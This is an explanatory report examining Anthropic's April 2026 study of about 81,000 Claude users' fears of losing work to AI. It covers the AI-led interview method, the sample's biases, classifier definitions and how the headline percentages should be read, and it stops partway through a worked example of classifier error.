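# Anthropic's April 2026 report on 81,000 Claude users and the fear of losing work to AI

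## What Anthropic published in April 2026 and the background to it

On April 22, 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude, published *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI*, a study of how Claude users think AI is affecting their work and income. The study draws on conversations that 80,508 users had with an AI interviewer in December 2025. Saffron Huang led the interviews, and Maxim Massenkoff, an economist at Anthropic, led the analysis and wrote the text. About one fifth of respondents voiced displacement concern, meaning any worry that they or others will lose work or income to AI. The report opens with three findings. People in occupations where Claude does more of the work were more worried about displacement, and so were people early in their careers. Respondents in the best-paid and the worst-paid occupations described the largest productivity gains,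 most often from doing things they could not do before. Those whose work AI had sped up the most were also more worried about losing it.

### Two publications from one set of interviews

The April report was the second to come out of these interviews. The first, Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, appeared on March 18, 2026, with Huang as lead author. It covered many hopes and fears among respondents in 159 countries, from getting a correct diagnosis to living under surveillance, and work was only one of its subjects. The interviewer had a fixed list of questions about what people wanted and did not want from AI. The count of concerns came from asking whether AI could develop in ways contrary to what the respondent valued, not from asking whether they were afraid for their job.

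Huang and her colleagues classed the worries of 22.3% of respondents as "jobs & economy", a category that covers inequality and stagnant wages as well as lost jobs. Only unreliability was a more common concern, at 26.7%. In a separate count in the same publication, 18% discussed economic displacement in some depth. Concern about jobs and the economy also predicted a person's overall attitude to AI better than any other concern did, so the company's economists had good reason to go back to the transcripts.

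The two publications seem to disagree on one point. In March, Huang and colleagues wrote that worry about displacement was spread fairly evenly across job categories, but in April, Massenkoff and Huang found clear differences between occupations. This is probably because they measured different things. The March comparison covered worry about economic displacement in general, across broad categories such as freelancers, entrepreneurs and employees of institutions. The April comparison covered people's fears for their own roles, by occupation. For example, a teacher and a programmer could be equally uneasy about AI and employment while only the programmer expects to be replaced.

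On December 4, 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude instructed to conduct research interviews, and opened a public interview to Claude users for a week. On March 5, 2026, the company released a measure of how much of each occupation's work Claude is seen doing, which it calls observed exposure. Axios' *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector* (2026) described the measure as an early-warning system for a bust in white-collar employment. Anthropic published the report on hopes and fears on March 18 and the one on work and money five weeks later.

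Respondents gave their interviews in December, before Anthropic published its ranking of occupations in March, so they were not simply repeating that ranking when their worry followed observed exposure, the main finding. But they had many other ways to form a view. Anthropic had been publishing figures since early 2025 on which tasks people bring to Claude, and programmers could see for themselves that AI writes code.

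### Anthropic, Claude and the Economic Index

Claude is Anthropic's series of large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce text and code. The first version came out in March 2023, according to eWeek's *Understanding AI's Impact on the Economy*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, started the company after leaving OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, where he had been vice president of research. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter, and it says its mission is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. It also employs a team of economists, whose aim, according to the company's *Economics* page, is to supply data that workers, employers and policymakers can act on.

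The team's main product is the Anthropic Economic Index, a continuing series of reports on the work tasks people use Claude for. PPC Land (2025) dates its launch to February 10, 2025. The founding paper, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), by Kunal Handa and colleagues, used an automated, privacy-protecting system to match more than four million conversations to the tasks that make up American occupations. The results showed how widely AI had spread through each occupation and how people used it. Software development and writing made up nearly half of all use. About 36% of occupations showed AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks.

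Handa and colleagues also split usage into augmentation (57%), where a person works with Claude on a task, and automation (43%), where the person hands the task over with little further involvement. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* reported that by the fourth edition, in January 2026, the share of jobs with AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks had risen to 49%, and augmentation on the Claude site had fallen to 52%.

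Such data do not show who is typing. A request for help with an app is classified as programming no matter who makes it, and the people in the April report include a landscaper building a music application and a delivery driver setting up an online shop. When Anthropic introduced the interviewing tool, it said it had built the tool because it could see what happened inside a conversation but not what people did with the result or how they felt about it.

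A trial run with 1,250 professionals had already suggested that interviews and usage data would not always agree. In the interviews, 65% described AI's role in their work as mainly augmentation, while augmentation made up 47% of tasks in the usage data from that time. People may overestimate how much they contribute, or they may rework Claude's output after the chat ends, which conversation logs would not record.

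Before April 2026, Anthropic had no link between its usage data and what users thought. Massenkoff and Huang linked the two by occupation. They had Claude infer each respondent's line of work from remarks in the interview, then compared the share of worried people in each occupation with that occupation's observed exposure. The result is a correlation, which means that two quantities tend to rise or fall together, whatever the cause. They gave its size in percentage points, which measure the difference between two percentages. For example, going from 5% to 8% is a rise of 3 percentage points, even though 8% is 60% larger than 5%.

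The link is loose because it matches each person to the average use of Claude in their occupation, not to their own use. The Economic Index Survey, which Anthropic launched the same month, asks users directly about their work. In the first results, reported in its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) matched the answers of about 9,700 people to samples of their own sessions.

### What displacement means

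Job displacement means losing work or income because a machine now does what a person did or would have done. The term covers three different events, and much of the argument about AI and employment arises because people have different ones in mind.

The clearest form of losing work to AI is losing a job. One respondent, an American technical support specialist, told the interviewer they had been laid off in May because the company wanted to replace them with an AI system. Layoffs like this show up in unemployment figures, at least until the person finds another job.

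Losing part of a job is harder to see. The worker keeps the position while software takes over some of the tasks, and whether that does harm depends on what fills the time. A therapist who spends less of the week on paperwork can see more clients. A data entry worker, whose job is mostly routine, may have little other work to move on to. Sometimes the remaining work gets worse. A software developer in the interviews complained that project managers began handing out harder and harder assignments once AI arrived.

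When an employer leaves a vacancy unfilled, no one is dismissed, but someone who might have been hired, usually someone young, misses out on a job. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, the paper that introduced observed exposure, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) explain why statistics can miss this. In the survey they used, many young people looking for a first job have no previous occupation on record, so they can't be matched to a level of exposure. Others stop looking or go back to school, and so aren't counted as unemployed.

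The distinction matters in practice because hiring and layoffs can change independently. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), published in November, people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring. These accounts are self-reported and come from customers of one AI company, but a study of layoffs alone would have found almost nothing at such firms.

The April report's two measures do not cover these events equally well. Displacement concern is broad enough to cover all of them, and it includes worry on behalf of others, such as one developer's fear that AI would replace junior positions. Job threat is narrower. It counts respondents who said that AI was already replacing or greatly reducing their own role, or soon would, so it covers the loss of a job or a large part of one. It is poorly suited to graduates who cannot get a first job, because they have no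 role to lose. Both measures record what people said rather than the number of jobs lost.

### Amodei's warning

People were debating the question well before the interviews, and Anthropic's own chief executive, Dario Amodei, had done much to prompt the debate. In an interview published in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* on May 28, 2025, he warned that within one to five years AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20%. He was referring to jobs in technology, finance, law and consulting. For comparison, U.S. unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026.

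Axios described how Amodei and others feared AI would displace workers. Language models improve until they match people at more and more tasks. Companies then see the savings and act on them at about the same time. They first stop opening new positions, then stop refilling vacant ones, and finally replace existing staff with agents, AI systems that carry out whole pieces of work on their own. Entry-level jobs go first in this account because they consist largely of work the models already do well, such as document review for a junior lawyer. By this reasoning, a steady unemployment rate would offer little reassurance, because companies cut hiring before they replace existing staff.

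Amodei (2026) repeated the forecast in slightly different words in a January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as expecting AI to "disrupt 50% of entry-level white-collar jobs", again within one to five years. Disrupting a job is less than wiping it out, and a job that loses half its tasks would arguably count as disrupted, so anyone judging the forecast later will have to choose which version to use.

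Amodei says he gives the warning because the producers of a technology owe the public honesty about where it is heading. He acknowledged to Axios that it is strange for a company to tell people to worry about what it is building, and that critics accuse him of hyping his product. Their suspicion is reasonable, because customers would pay for a machine that can replace half of all junior office staff, but it does not show that he is wrong. The 2025 usage figures, which journalists have often set against his warning, do not show this either. People mostly worked alongside Claude that year, which is compatible with many outcomes by 2030.

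Amodei's emphasis has since shifted, as Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*. In May 2026 Amodei suggested that when AI does 90% of a job, the remaining 10% can grow to fill a person's whole day and make them far more productive. In June he again argued that large, lasting job loss might be inherent in the technology. He also called for better data on displacement, incentives for employers to keep people on, and perhaps a universal basic income if demand for labor fell permanently, Fortune (2026) reported. In July Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that he saw no significant effect of AI on the American labor market so far and did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. The company's official position, in Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026),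 is that it is trying to prevent or minimize displacement but that some may be unavoidable.

The May 2025 version matters most for the interviews because it had been circulating for about six months when they began. Some respondents had surely heard it, which affects what their worry can tell us. In the March analysis, the 18% who discussed economic displacement were made up of 4% who had experienced it or seen it happen to others and 14% who expected it. Since most of this fear was about the future, it owed something to what people had read.

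### Opinions from December 2025

Most respondents would have based their impressions on the Claude models in use around November 2025. The fourth Economic Index report (Anthropic, 2026) covers usage in that month, just before the release of Opus 4.5, and Anthropic's summary of the report adds that most of the conversations ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Much stronger models followed in 2026, and by June Anthropic was reporting that sessions increasingly consisted of long tasks that Claude carries out as an agent, whereas a year earlier most had been conversations.

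Anthropic itself gives an idea of how far this can go, though it is an extreme case because it makes the product. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and that junior positions made up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring than before.

The April figures can't be taken as what Claude users think at the end of 2026, and it isn't obvious which way opinion would have moved since. People have more to fear from stronger models, but in the June survey the users who handed the most work to Claude were also the most optimistic about their pay and job security.

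## How the interviews were held and who answered

During the week in December 2025 when the interview was open, a pop-up in Claude asked users to take part in research on their vision for the future of AI. At launch, Anthropic offered the interview only to people who were on its plans for individuals (Free, Pro and Max) and had signed up at least two weeks earlier, though it later wrote that it had invited everyone with a Claude.ai account. The respondent who wrote *anthropic research subject #80,508* saw the pop-up on December 9 and found that the interview felt no different from chatting with Claude.

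Anthropic told users before they agreed to take part that it would use their answers for research and might publish them with identifying details removed. In its privacy notice for the December sessions, it also reserved the right to use the answers to improve its models and to store them for up to five years. Staff read the interviews without seeing users' account IDs and checked quotations again for identifying details before publishing them. Removing such details does not always prevent identification. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) linked 6 of 24 transcripts from an earlier trial of the tool to specific scientific publications.

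If a user had switched on Claude's memory feature, the interviewer could also draw on that person's earlier conversations. This may have happened in *Interview with Claude* (2025), a transcript that a visual effects artist posted online. The interviewer lists n8n, an automation program, among the artist's tools, although the artist never mentions it in the conversation. So Claude may have had information about some respondents' jobs before they mentioned them.

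### The questions

Claude held the interviews in writing, though respondents could dictate their answers, and it composed follow-ups to suit each reply. Three respondents have published full transcripts, and all three contain the same opening message and the same main questions in the same order. The opening message told people that they were talking to an AI interviewer from Anthropic, that it would take 10 to 15 minutes, and that they should not share private information. It mentioned concerns about AI as one of the subjects to come. The main questions followed, given here in Anthropic's published wording where it is short enough to quote:

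1. "What's the last thing you used an AI chatbot for?"
2. "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" The interviewer then asked about the larger hope behind the wish.
3. "Has AI ever taken a step towards that vision for you?"
4. Could people develop or deploy AI in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value"?
5. Did the respondent want to add anything about AI chatbots or their place in society?

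Before the last question, the interviewer went back to one of the respondent's earlier remarks and offered the chance to stop there.

None of these questions mentions jobs, pay or employers. People who feared for their jobs had to raise the subject themselves, most naturally in reply to question 4 or 5. The three transcripts show how much whether they did depended on the course of the conversation.

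The visual effects artist brought up losing work to AI at question 4. The small projects that used to pay the bills had disappeared because clients now used video generators, and the artist was planning to leave the field. Claude followed up on this and later asked what role the artist saw for themselves in the future. In *My interview with the Claude AI Interviewer*, by austegard.com, the respondent complained at question 4 about censored and overly commercial chatbots. They mentioned people who lose their work to AI only at question 5, in a comparison with coal miners, and Claude then thanked them and closed the interview. The third respondent disliked the idea of autonomous systems replacing large parts of the economy and worried about becoming a "human button pusher". Claude asked what that would mean for their work or identity, but not whether they expected to lose their job.

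Three people who chose to publish their interviews can't represent 80,508, but they do show that not mentioning jobs is weak evidence of being unworried. About one fifth of respondents voiced concern about displacement, and more would probably have said yes to a direct question. An open question has the advantage of not planting the idea. People who bring up job loss unprompted must already have had it on their minds, which is presumably why Massenkoff and Huang call the large share of economic worries a strong signal in itself. They also say that surveys with direct questions should confirm their findings.

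The order of the questions probably lowered the figure further. Before question 4, respondents had spent at least half the interview on their wishes and on a time when AI had helped. The question also asked what would go against their vision, so someone who had just wished for an AI to run the household would think of privacy or unreliable reminders before layoffs. Anthropic acknowledges that the order may have made people dwell on the positive and that some may have put in less effort towards the end. Hybrid Horizons' *What do you want from AI?*, a newsletter article on the March publication, reports that nearly 98% gave a substantive answer about their wishes and 88% about their concerns.

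Anthropic argues that the order of the questions can't fully explain why people who mentioned a benefit of AI were also more likely to mention the matching harm. If it did, the link should have been about equally strong for every topic, but hopes and fears appeared together between 1.6 and 3 times as often as chance would predict, depending on the topic. This is a fair point about how hopes and fears go together, but it doesn't rule out that the order affected how many people mentioned a fear.

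A low overall figure would have little effect on the April report's comparison between occupations if everyone had the same opportunity to bring up their job, but some people may have had more than others. A programmer who last used Claude to fix code is already talking about work when asked about concerns, while a teacher who last used it to plan a holiday is not. If people in occupations with heavy Claude use spent more of the interview on work, they would mention threats to their work more often even if they were no more afraid than anyone else.

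### Who answered

The 80,508 respondents came from 159 countries and used 70 languages. Anthropic believes this is the largest qualitative study ever conducted, ahead of an archive of Holocaust testimony and a World Bank study of poverty, which each had about 60,000 participants. Anthropic's regional counts, rounded to the nearest thousand or so, appear below with the share of respondents in each region who were worried about jobs and the economy.

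| Region | Respondents | Worried about jobs and the economy |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 23,000 | 24.6% |
| Western Europe | 15,000 | 22.5% |
| East Asia | 10,000 | 21.9% |
| Southern and Eastern Europe | 9,000 | 22.1% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 8,000 | 18.5% |
| South Asia | 5,000 | 21.5% |
| Southeast Asia | 3,000 | 19.3% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 2,000 | 18.2% |
| Middle East | 2,000 | 19.9% |
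| Oceania | 2,000 | 24.3% |
| North Africa | 1,000 | 18.2% |
| Central Asia | under 1,000 | 15.9% |

Nearly half of the respondents came from North America and Western Europe. Sim, a reporter for the technology site DIGIT, counts 3,219 in the United Kingdom, more than in all of Sub-Saharan Africa. If every region were weighted equally, the share of respondents worried about jobs and the economy would fall only slightly, from 22.3% to about 20.6%.

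Which people answered within each region matters more. In a random sample of 80,508 people, a result of 22% would have a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points. But that margin covers only random sampling error, and this sample was not random, because people had chosen to use Claude and then chosen to answer. For its separate Public Record survey, Anthropic questioned 51,993 Americans through the polling company YouGov in November and December 2025 and weighted the answers to match the census. That smaller sample is a far better guide to what Americans think, but the interviews reached many more countries and let people explain themselves.

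### Who is missing

Anthropic gives no response rate in the main text of either publication, so readers can't tell whether one in ten people who saw the pop-up took part or one in a thousand. Users who declined probably had less time for a typed conversation of 10 to 15 minutes, or less to say. Enthusiasts and people with a grievance would both have been keen to take part, so the reported level of worry could be too high or too low.

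The most important group missing among Claude users is people with business accounts. Anthropic did not offer the interview in Claude for Work or through the API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software. Some employees with a work account will also have had a personal one, but many won't. Massenkoff and Huang suggest that people with personal accounts could be more likely to think they benefit from AI themselves. This seems right, since someone who uses Claude for a side business keeps the earnings, while an employee who finishes early may just get more work. Leaving out business accounts probably also lowers the level of worry in the results, because those users' employers have already bought the technology. But companies that buy Claude may also be doing well, and their staff may feel secure.

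The survey also leaves out everyone who does not use Claude. Kirchner, in *AI Use*, an article for the German technology news site heise, points out that a survey of only AI users will naturally find more advantages than disadvantages, though he adds that such people at least know what they are talking about. The direction of the bias is clear for questions about how useful AI is, but less clear for fear of job loss, since some people avoid AI because it threatens their livelihood and others because they think it is a fad that threatens nobody.

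The sample leaves out people who tried Claude and gave up, who are the most likely to have been disappointed. Anthropic acknowledges that its respondents had already found enough value in AI to keep using it. They should therefore report large productivity gains more often than a sample of everyone who had ever tried Claude would. The sample would also miss the fears of someone like a translator who lost her clients to AI and closed her account in anger.

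These problems affect comparisons between occupations less than the overall percentages, but only if the selection worked in roughly the same way in every occupation. Programmers use Claude a great deal, so one with an account is fairly typical of the profession. An elementary school teacher who has a personal account and spends 15 minutes on a research interview may be much less typical of teachers. If such teachers are less worried about AI than most teachers, the gap in worry between teachers and programmers would look wider than it is.

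### The trial with 1,250 professionals

Before the public interviews, Anthropic held a trial run with participants recruited through crowdworking platforms, websites where people do small tasks for pay. It accepted only people whose main job was something else. A general group of 1,000 came from many occupations, most often education (17%), computing and mathematics (16%), and the arts and media (14%). The rest were 125 creative professionals and 125 scientists.

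Anthropic first gave Claude its research goals, its hypotheses about each group and advice on good interviewing. Claude used these to draft an interview plan with questions, which researchers edited. Claude then held the interviews, which lasted 10 to 15 minutes each. Finally, a researcher and Claude analyzed the transcripts together, and a separate AI tool identified recurring themes and counted how many people had raised each one.

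On a scale from 1 to 7, 97.6% of participants rated their satisfaction with the interview at 5 or higher, about 97% gave similar scores for how well the conversation had captured their thoughts, and 99% would recommend the format. These figures show that the tool could hold more than a thousand conversations without putting people off, but they are weaker evidence that it drew out what people really thought. Anthropic reported no comparison with human interviewers, and people who are paid to take surveys have reasons to rate them kindly. Anthropic also lists several limitations, including that participants knew an AI was asking them about AI, which may have changed their answers, and that a text interview misses tone of voice and facial expression.

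Unlike the December interviews, the trial was also specifically about AI at work, and 55% of the general group expressed anxiety about what AI would mean for their future. The questions can't be assumed to explain the whole gap between 55% and one fifth, because the groups and the measures also differ. Still, the gap is what one would expect if many people worry about AI and work but mention it only when the conversation turns to that subject.

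### Whether an AI can hold a research interview

Cotter, De and Kumar (2026) objected to the method itself in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI's Contributions*. They study digital technology at Penn State, largely through interviews. They distinguish qualitative data, the words people produce, from qualitative inquiry, the work of understanding what those words mean to the person who said them. In their view, inquiry requires a human.

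Cotter and her colleagues give two main reasons. The first is what they call positionality, meaning that an interviewer's background and relation to the people interviewed affect what she asks, what she notices and what people will tell her. Someone who grew up poor may talk more freely about debt to an interviewer who did too. Claude has no life history to share, but it is not neutral, since it learned from texts full of common stereotypes. The second is reflexivity, the habit of examining how one's assumptions have affected the research and telling readers about it. They argue that an AI cannot do this.

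This matters less for the April report, because Massenkoff and Huang mostly counted how many people mentioned a fear and compared the counts, which requires a consistent interviewer more than an empathetic one. Who conducts the interview still matters, though, because Claude was asking people about AI on behalf of the company that makes it, and some respondents may have softened their criticism as a result. The visual effects artist did not, and ended by asking Anthropic's staff whether they considered a single mother in data entry redundant.

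Several studies have compared AI and human interviewers directly. In the most demanding, *Conversations at Scale*, Geiecke and Jaravel (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the interviewer and had sociology PhD students grade the transcripts. In a first test, the students gave two grades to each of 20 AI interviews, on a scale where 3 meant as good as an average human expert working by text chat. The average grade was 2.95, and no interview received a 5.

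In a second test, Geiecke and Jaravel also had PhD students and recent graduates interview people face to face and by text chat, and added an AI interviewer that used voice. The graders did not know which kind of interview they were reading. They gave every transcript two grades, one relative to what an expert could have achieved by text chat and one relative to what an expert could have achieved face to face.

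| Interview | Average grade against text-chat standard | Average grade against face-to-face standard |
|---|---|---|
| Human, face to face | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Human, text chat | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| AI, text chat | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| AI, voice | 3.9 | 3.4 |

The AI did better than humans in text chat, and humans did best in person when the graders judged by that standard. But each average rests on 15 to 17 grades, and the AI's lead over humans in text chat is small enough to be chance. The results suggest that human interviewers lose much of their advantage when they have to type. Anthropic's interviews were text chats, so the fair comparison is with humans interviewing by text, though Anthropic could not have hired people to hold 80,000 conversations.

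In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a human or an AI interviewer. Both kinds of interviewer used the same chat window and the same guide, which was about asking for help with studies. The human interviewers were trained but not experts. The AI asked an average of 31 questions, compared with 14 for the humans, and collected 65% more text in a similar time. Individual answers were shorter with the AI, though this could have been chance. Two coders rated how specific the answers were on a scale from 1 to 5, giving the AI interviews an average of 3.6 and the human ones 3.8. With so few students, Guven and colleagues could not rule out a considerable human advantage of about 0.7 points. Five of the 20 students interviewed by the AI skipped questions, while none of the 21 interviewed by a human did. Perhaps it is easier to refuse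 a machine, or the students were tired of its follow-ups.

Guven and colleagues used a small, freely available model that was much weaker than Claude. They had to discard its first four interviews because it malfunctioned. Their results may therefore understate what a stronger model can do.

Other comparisons had broadly similar results. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2024) found that an AI and student interviewers broke the interviewing rules about equally often, but in different ways. The students more often forgot to restate an answer to check that they had understood it. They also accounted for 75% of the cases in which an interviewer suggested an answer, which gives the AI an advantage in a study of unprompted worries. In a later paper with the same main title, *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), respondents rated the AI above the midpoint of the scale for politeness, clarity,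 impartiality and compassion, though lower for compassion than for the other three. *MimiTalk* (2025), which had only ten participants, found human interviews richer in context and AI interviews more systematic.

These studies partly answer the practical doubt about whether an AI can get people to talk usefully. They largely don't address the deeper objection from Cotter and colleagues, because a good transcript is still data in their sense, and someone has to interpret it.

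A reader of Hybrid Horizons who had run large surveys inside software products questioned whether Anthropic needed a conversation at all, writing that simple open questions had drawn equally personal answers. The evidence on this is mixed. When Geiecke and Jaravel asked Americans what gave their lives meaning, people wrote 142% more in AI interviews than in plain text boxes. But Geiecke and Jaravel also cite an experiment by Cuevas and colleagues in which an AI interviewer pleased respondents more than a program with fixed follow-up questions did, but didn't get richer answers.

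In the interviews for the April report, Claude decided which remarks to follow up on. Fixed follow-up questions would have given everyone the same prompts to talk about their work. Cotter and colleagues point out that Anthropic did not specify the prompts or hypotheses behind the follow-up questions, so outsiders can't check whether Claude pressed programmers and teachers equally hard about their jobs.

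## How answers in free text were turned into numbers

After the interviews, Claude also read the transcripts. Anthropic built classifiers by giving Claude written instructions to read an interview and return either a label, such as an occupation, or a score on a scale. Almost every percentage in the March and April publications comes from counting the labels Claude assigned, so its meaning depends on those instructions.

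Anthropic also used Claude to filter the interviews, which cut 112,846 responses to 80,508, a drop of about 29%, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic’s 81,000-User Survey Finds AI Users Chase Productivity*. Anthropic wrote in March that it filtered out people who did not answer the question about concerns, which may explain part of the reduction. Someone who quit before that question would then not be counted as either worried or unworried.

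### What Claude looked for

None of the main questions asked for the respondent's occupation. Claude inferred it from the first answer, about the last thing the person had used a chatbot for, or from remarks elsewhere in the interview. These sometimes gave little evidence. In *anthropic research subject #80,508*, the respondent first said they had been writing code for the startup where they worked and rewriting a social media post. The respondent was probably a software developer, but could also have been the founder of a small startup.

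Inferring someone's job from their last use of a chatbot can go wrong when that use had nothing to do with their job. If the landscaper with the music application said only that he had asked for help with code, Claude could have classified him as a programmer. Programming has a high observed exposure because people use Claude for so much code, so the landscaper would get a high exposure score because of his hobby. With enough such cases, a comparison between occupations would partly compare people who use Claude for code with people who don't.

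Anthropic apparently tested for this. A summary of the April report on Fabio Giglietto's website mentions robustness checks, which repeated analyses using only the roughly 11% of respondents who had stated their occupation outright. That would be about 8,900 people, enough to compare the most exposed quarter with the least exposed, but it would leave few people in most single occupations. The 11% figure is secondhand, and the summary doesn't include the results of the checks. Anthropic's own web article mentions only that many participants brought up their line of work in passing. If 11% is right, Claude inferred most of the occupations in the analysis.

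Claude inferred career stage from similar clues. In Anthropic's two examples, several users mentioned homework, which put them in the early-career group, and many mentioned running a business and being involved in hiring, which put them in the senior group. These clues are only loosely related to age or experience. A 45-year-old nurse who has gone back to college also has homework, and a 22-year-old with an online shop and one assistant runs a business. An employee ten years into an ordinary job probably gives fewer clues of either kind.

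The rule for job threat is the most important one in the April report. Claude looked for direct quotes in which respondents indicated that their own role was at risk, and then interpreted them. Respondents counted as reporting a job threat if they said that AI was already replacing or substantially reducing their role, or was likely to do so in the near term.

Some interviews are easy to code under this rule. The visual effects artist who lost small projects to video generators counts. A developer who warned that AI could replace junior positions does not count, unless they hold one themselves. The developer whose project managers were handing out harder assignments does not count either, because that person had more work than before.

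Other answers are harder to classify. The April report opens with a software engineer who was "pretty much 24/7 concerned about losing my job eventually to A.I." The fear is clear, but "eventually" is not the near term. A market researcher was equally vague, saying that AI may replace their work "in the future". The remark about autonomous systems in *anthropic research subject #80,508* could reasonably count as displacement concern but not as job threat, since the respondent added that the technology was nowhere near replacing large parts of the economy. How Claude classified such remarks depends on the exact wording of its instructions, and Anthropic includes example prompts in the appendix to the PDF version of the report.

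Claude also scored productivity and speedup on two separate scales from 1 to 7. On the productivity scale, 1 means less productive, 2 means no change, and anything higher is a gain. Anthropic had shifted the labels because nearly all answers fell at the top of the original scale. Someone who had built a website in four or five days instead of months got a 7, someone who finished a four-hour task in half the time got a 5, and someone who needed several attempts to get usable code got a 2. On the speedup scale, 1 means work has become much slower, 7 means much faster, and 4 means no change, whereas a 4 on the productivity scale is a moderate gain.

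Two further classifiers sorted the gains. One recorded whether a gain meant doing new things (scope) or doing the same things faster, better, or at lower cost. The other recorded whether the benefit went to the respondent, an employer or client, or an AI company, and it also captured the view that AI would be a net negative.

### "One fifth" and the figures it is confused with

Four measures of worry about work come from the same interviews. The headcounts below are rough and based on the assumption that each percentage is a share of all 80,508 respondents.

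| Measure | Published | Share | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any concern about jobs or the economy | March | 22.3% | 18,000 |
| Economic displacement, discussed substantively as a harm | March | 18% | 14,500 |
| – had seen it | March | 4% | 3,200 |
| – expected it | March | 14% | 11,300 |
| Displacement concern | April | "one fifth" | 16,000 |
| Job threat (own role only) | April | no overall figure in the article | – |

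The 22.3% comes from a classifier that could assign several concerns to one person. Huang and colleagues found an average of 2.3 concerns per respondent, and the shares for their 13 main categories add up to about 194%. So 22.3% is the share of people who raised jobs or the economy at all, and for many of them it may not have been the main worry. The category also includes inequality, so it would count people who have no job to lose, such as a retired engineer who complained that AI would make a few investors rich.

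The 18% comes from a separate count, in which Claude looked for five pairs of benefits and harms anywhere in the interview. To be counted, a person had to discuss displacement substantively. Claude also recorded whether they spoke from experience or expected it to happen. Watching a colleague lose work counted as experience, but reading about layoffs in the news did not.

The two March counts can differ a lot on the same subject, even though they come from the same transcripts. Unreliability came to 26.7% in the count of concerns and 37% in the count of harms. For work, the harm count was lower, probably because its category left out inequality and the general state of the economy. None of these gaps shows a change in opinion, since everyone gave their interview in the same week.

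Massenkoff and Huang do not explain which count their "one fifth" comes from. Their phrase, concern about economic displacement, most closely matches the 18% figure, but 22.3% would also round to a fifth, and they may have done a new count. The lowest and highest figures differ by about 3,500 people, so the uncertainty is not very large.

Confusing any of these with job threat is a bigger mistake, and the April report makes it easy to do. Its chart of worry by career stage is titled "Concern about economic displacement", but according to the caption, the bars show job threat. The paper *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026) attributes the one fifth to "workers in AI-exposed jobs". That figure is a share of all respondents, including those in jobs where Claude does very little. The April report's results for exposed occupations measure job threat, which is narrower and should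 give lower percentages.

### How many people each result covers

Many of the April percentages are shares of a smaller group, because Claude could only score what people had talked about.

| Result | Who is included | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement concern | All respondents | 80,500 |
| Job threat by occupation | Respondents with an inferred occupation | Not given in the article |
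| Job threat by career stage | About half of respondents | 40,000 |
| Average productivity score | The 58% who gave a clear indication | 46,700 |
| Who receives the gains | About a quarter of respondents | 20,000 |
| Job threat by speedup | Respondents with an inferred speedup | Not given in the article |

These bases greatly affect some results. Anthropic reports that 10% of the respondents who named a recipient thought employers or clients were asking for and getting more work. That is about 2,000 people, or 2.5% of everyone interviewed, so treating the 10% as a share of all respondents would overstate the group's size fourfold.

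The 3% who reported a negative or neutral effect on productivity seems to be a share of all respondents, because Anthropic gives it alongside the 42% who gave no clear indication. That would be about 2,400 people, or roughly 5% of those who gave a clear indication. The percentages for types of gain are instead shares of users who explicitly mentioned productivity effects. If these users are the 58% who gave a clear indication, the 48% who described a gain in scope come to about 22,000 people.

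Some comparisons need two inferences about the same person. To find out whether early-career workers benefit less often than senior ones, Anthropic needed respondents whose career stage it could infer and who had also named a recipient of the benefits. If these two conditions are unrelated, about one respondent in eight meets both, or 10,000 people. With that many people, chance is a small problem. A more serious problem is that people who talk about productivity without being asked may do so because they have a gain to report.

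Anthropic also treated missing information differently across measures. Claude put people who gave no clear sign of being more or less productive in a separate group, which the productivity average excludes. The job threat percentage for an occupation is the share of its respondents who said that AI was replacing their role or soon would, so a person who never mentioned the subject lowers the figure as much as one who said their job was safe.

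One fifth of respondents voiced a worry about losing work to AI, but we can't infer that the other four fifths were not worried, because some may not have mentioned it. Leaving aside classifier mistakes, the share who voiced the worry equals the share who had it multiplied by the proportion of worried respondents who mentioned it. The result would be 20% if 25% of respondents were worried and 80% of them mentioned it, or if 50% were worried and 40% of them mentioned it. Both cases are consistent with the interviews.

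The March figures indicate roughly how many people fall into the uncertain group. About 11% of respondents expressed no concern, and they can fairly be called unworried. Another 22.3% raised jobs or the economy. The remaining two thirds, around 54,000 people, raised other worries but not this one. Some of them will have felt safe in their job, while others never got to the subject. For its Public Record survey of Americans, Anthropic showed people a list of 20 possible harms and asked them to flag the ones that applied, so anyone who left a harm unflagged had at least had the chance to consider it.

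### What happens when Claude makes mistakes

Even a good classifier gets some interviews wrong, and for a rare answer like job threat, a few mistakes can change a comparison a great deal. As an invented example, suppose two occupations have 1,000 respondents each, and a careful human reader would find job threat in 30 interviews from the first (3%) and 90 from the second (9%). Suppose also that the classifier catches 80% of the real cases and wrongly flags 2% of the other interviews.

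| Invented example | First occupation | Second occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 30 | 90 |
| Real cases that the classifier catches | 24 | 72 |
| Other interviews that it wrongly flags | 19 of 970 | 18 of 910 |
| Total flagged | 43 | 90 |
| Measured rate | 4.3% | 9.0% |

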